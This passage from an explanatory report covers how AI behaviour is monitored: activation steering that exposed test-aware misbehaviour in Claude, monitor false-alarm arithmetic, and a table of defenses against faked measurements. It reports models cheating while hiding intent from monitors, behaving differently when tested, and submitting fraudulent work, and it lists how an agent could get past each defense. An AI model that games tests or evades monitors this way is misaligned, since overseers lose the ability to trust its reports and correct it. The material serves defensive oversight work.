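Researchers can also alter a model's activations and watch how its behavior changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behavior on some existing tests. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with recognizing a test, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. The rate without any test awareness might be higher, because the suppression was only partial, or lower, because altering activations can disturb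 a model's behavior in other ways. Either way, the original 0% was misleading, and reading the model's answers more carefully would not have revealed that.

Such methods are becoming more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

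Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and reviewers would soon get used to dismissing them. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which actions get a slower, more accurate check.

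It is unclear how well these methods will keep working. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood, and *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Training could be one cause. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing that it intended to. A model trained to satisfy a probe might similarly learn to avoid the pattern that the probe recognizes without changing its behavior.

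### Independent sensors, hidden checks and spot checks

No single defense protects against every way of faking a measurement. This conclusion is based on how the defenses work, and no experiment has compared them side by side.

| Defense | What it prevents | How an agent could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and logs that the agent can't edit | Changing the record afterwards | Fooling the sensor itself, for instance with a photograph |
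| Hidden tests | Tailoring the work to the test | Learning what passes from repeated attempts or from other agents |
| Human spot checks | Relying entirely on automatic measurements | Failing in a way that also fools the person |
| Reading internals | Hiding knowledge by leaving it out of the written reasoning | Representing the knowledge in a way that the method doesn't recognize |

Extra sensors help only to the extent that they fail independently. If an agent has a 10% chance of fooling any one sensor, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling three independent ones. But if all three store their readings on one computer, and the agent has a 1% chance of getting into that computer, its overall chance of fooling all three rises to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth sensor would barely change this. Moving one sensor's readings to a computer the agent can't reach would help more.

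Hidden tests have to stay hidden, and their results can reveal what they check. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an agent that submits 50 different wrong programs and learns each time whether it passed has a 92% chance that at least one will pass. Overseers can limit the number of attempts or keep a final set of tests to run only once. They should also keep accepted work out of shared libraries until it has passed those final tests, which might have stopped the fraudulent proofs from spreading. Hidden tests must also be correct, because a faulty test will reject honest work whether or not the agent can see it.

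Spot checks can reveal when the other measurements have stopped working. By the rule of three, if 5% of the runs that pass are fake, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. A person who recognizes only 39% of fakes, the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed, would need about 150 checks to have the same chance of recognizing one. Giving the person better evidence than the routine check uses is therefore worthwhile, even if it takes more time or money to get. An inspector can take a gripper apart to look for worn gears, or compare a sample of migrated records with a backup that the agent never had access to. In the vault, someone can open the door and test whether the stone is a diamond.
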